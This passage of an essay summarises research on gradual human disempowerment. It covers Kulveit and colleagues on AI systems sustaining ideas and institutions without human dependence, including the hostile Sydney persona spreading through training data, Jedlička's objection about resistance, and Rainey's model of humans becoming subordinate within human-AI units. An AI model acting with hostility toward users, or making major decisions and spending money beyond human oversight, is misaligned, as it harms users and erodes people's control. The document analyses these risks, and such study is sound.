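Harmful ideas have also depended on people. A belief system that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and read cultural material could keep an idea going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Conversations with Sydney went viral and entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the character spread partly because models reproduce it easily.

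In Lo and Zhao's model, systems that stop depending on people also lose their reason to help them, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument also covers ordinary production and government.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether one institution could correct another. For example, a state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their taxes. People might become richer than they are today and still lose influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems could use more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. They suggest tracking it, for instance by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised.

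Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the main cause of social change and leave out organised resistance. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People also act on what they expect. For example, depositors who fear that a sound bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore cause major conflict before the technology arrives, which he calls a social singularity. Progress might then stop, reverse or take different paths in different countries.

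The objection about feedback is somewhat overstated, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss how attempts by states and voters to correct the problem could backfire. But they don't estimate how strong such resistance would be, so they can't show that it would fail.

Timing probably matters most. A general strike is much more powerful when people do 60% of the work than when they do 5%. Jedlička's point about expectations is relevant because people who see the loss coming could act while institutions still need them. But they won't necessarily act to limit AI. When OpenAI decided to withdraw GPT-4o, ChatGPT users organised to keep it.

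### Humans and AI as one unit of selection

All these arguments treat people and AI systems as separate. Paul Rainey, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, asks when selection could act on the two together. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026, *Comptes Rendus. Biologies*), he compares this to single cells becoming multicellular organisms, or two kinds of microbe merging into the ancestor of animal and plant cells. "Autogenic" means the new component comes from within the lineage, as AI comes from people.

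For such a transition, Lewontin's three conditions must hold for the combination of human and AI, so the combination must itself reproduce and pass on its traits. Heavy use of AI or dependence on it isn't enough. Rainey describes three ways humans and AI might become more closely joined.

| Route | What happens | Does the combination reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting infrastructure | Developers keep updating AI systems that shape how people live, but the systems have no offspring | No |
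| Partnership | AI lineages reproduce by themselves and become tied to human partners | Yes, if the two reliably reproduce together |
| Inheritance | Each child receives an AI system derived from the one its parents used | Yes, if the child's system keeps what the parents' system learned |

He places today's language models in the first row and considers inheritance the clearest candidate for a real transition. It would need only a dependable rule for passing systems on, not any change to human genes. Families already hand down devices, subscriptions and settings, but a child who opens a chatbot account today gets much the same model as every other customer. The condition would begin to hold if children's systems resembled their parents' more than strangers', and if differences between the systems affected how many children people had. Even then, selection would go through only one round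 per human generation.

Companies could make the transition much faster. They rarely have offspring today, but Rainey suggests this could change if a company's routines, knowledge, training and decision rules were held in a portable AI system. An owner could copy the system to a new site and recruit new staff, and the new company would resemble the old one. If this happened once a year, 25 to 30 generations of companies would pass in one human generation. The market would favour whichever combinations of staff and AI left the most descendants, and companies would tend to keep the people who complied with the system.

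In earlier transitions, the parts lost much of their independence. The microbes that became mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could likewise become essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them.

He calls his analysis of humans and AI speculative. Unlike mitochondria, employees can still resign and start a rival company, though that freedom would matter less if every rival needed a copy of the same system to compete. An early sign of the transition would be a group of companies whose new branches inherit the AI system and its way of working but hardly any of the original staff.
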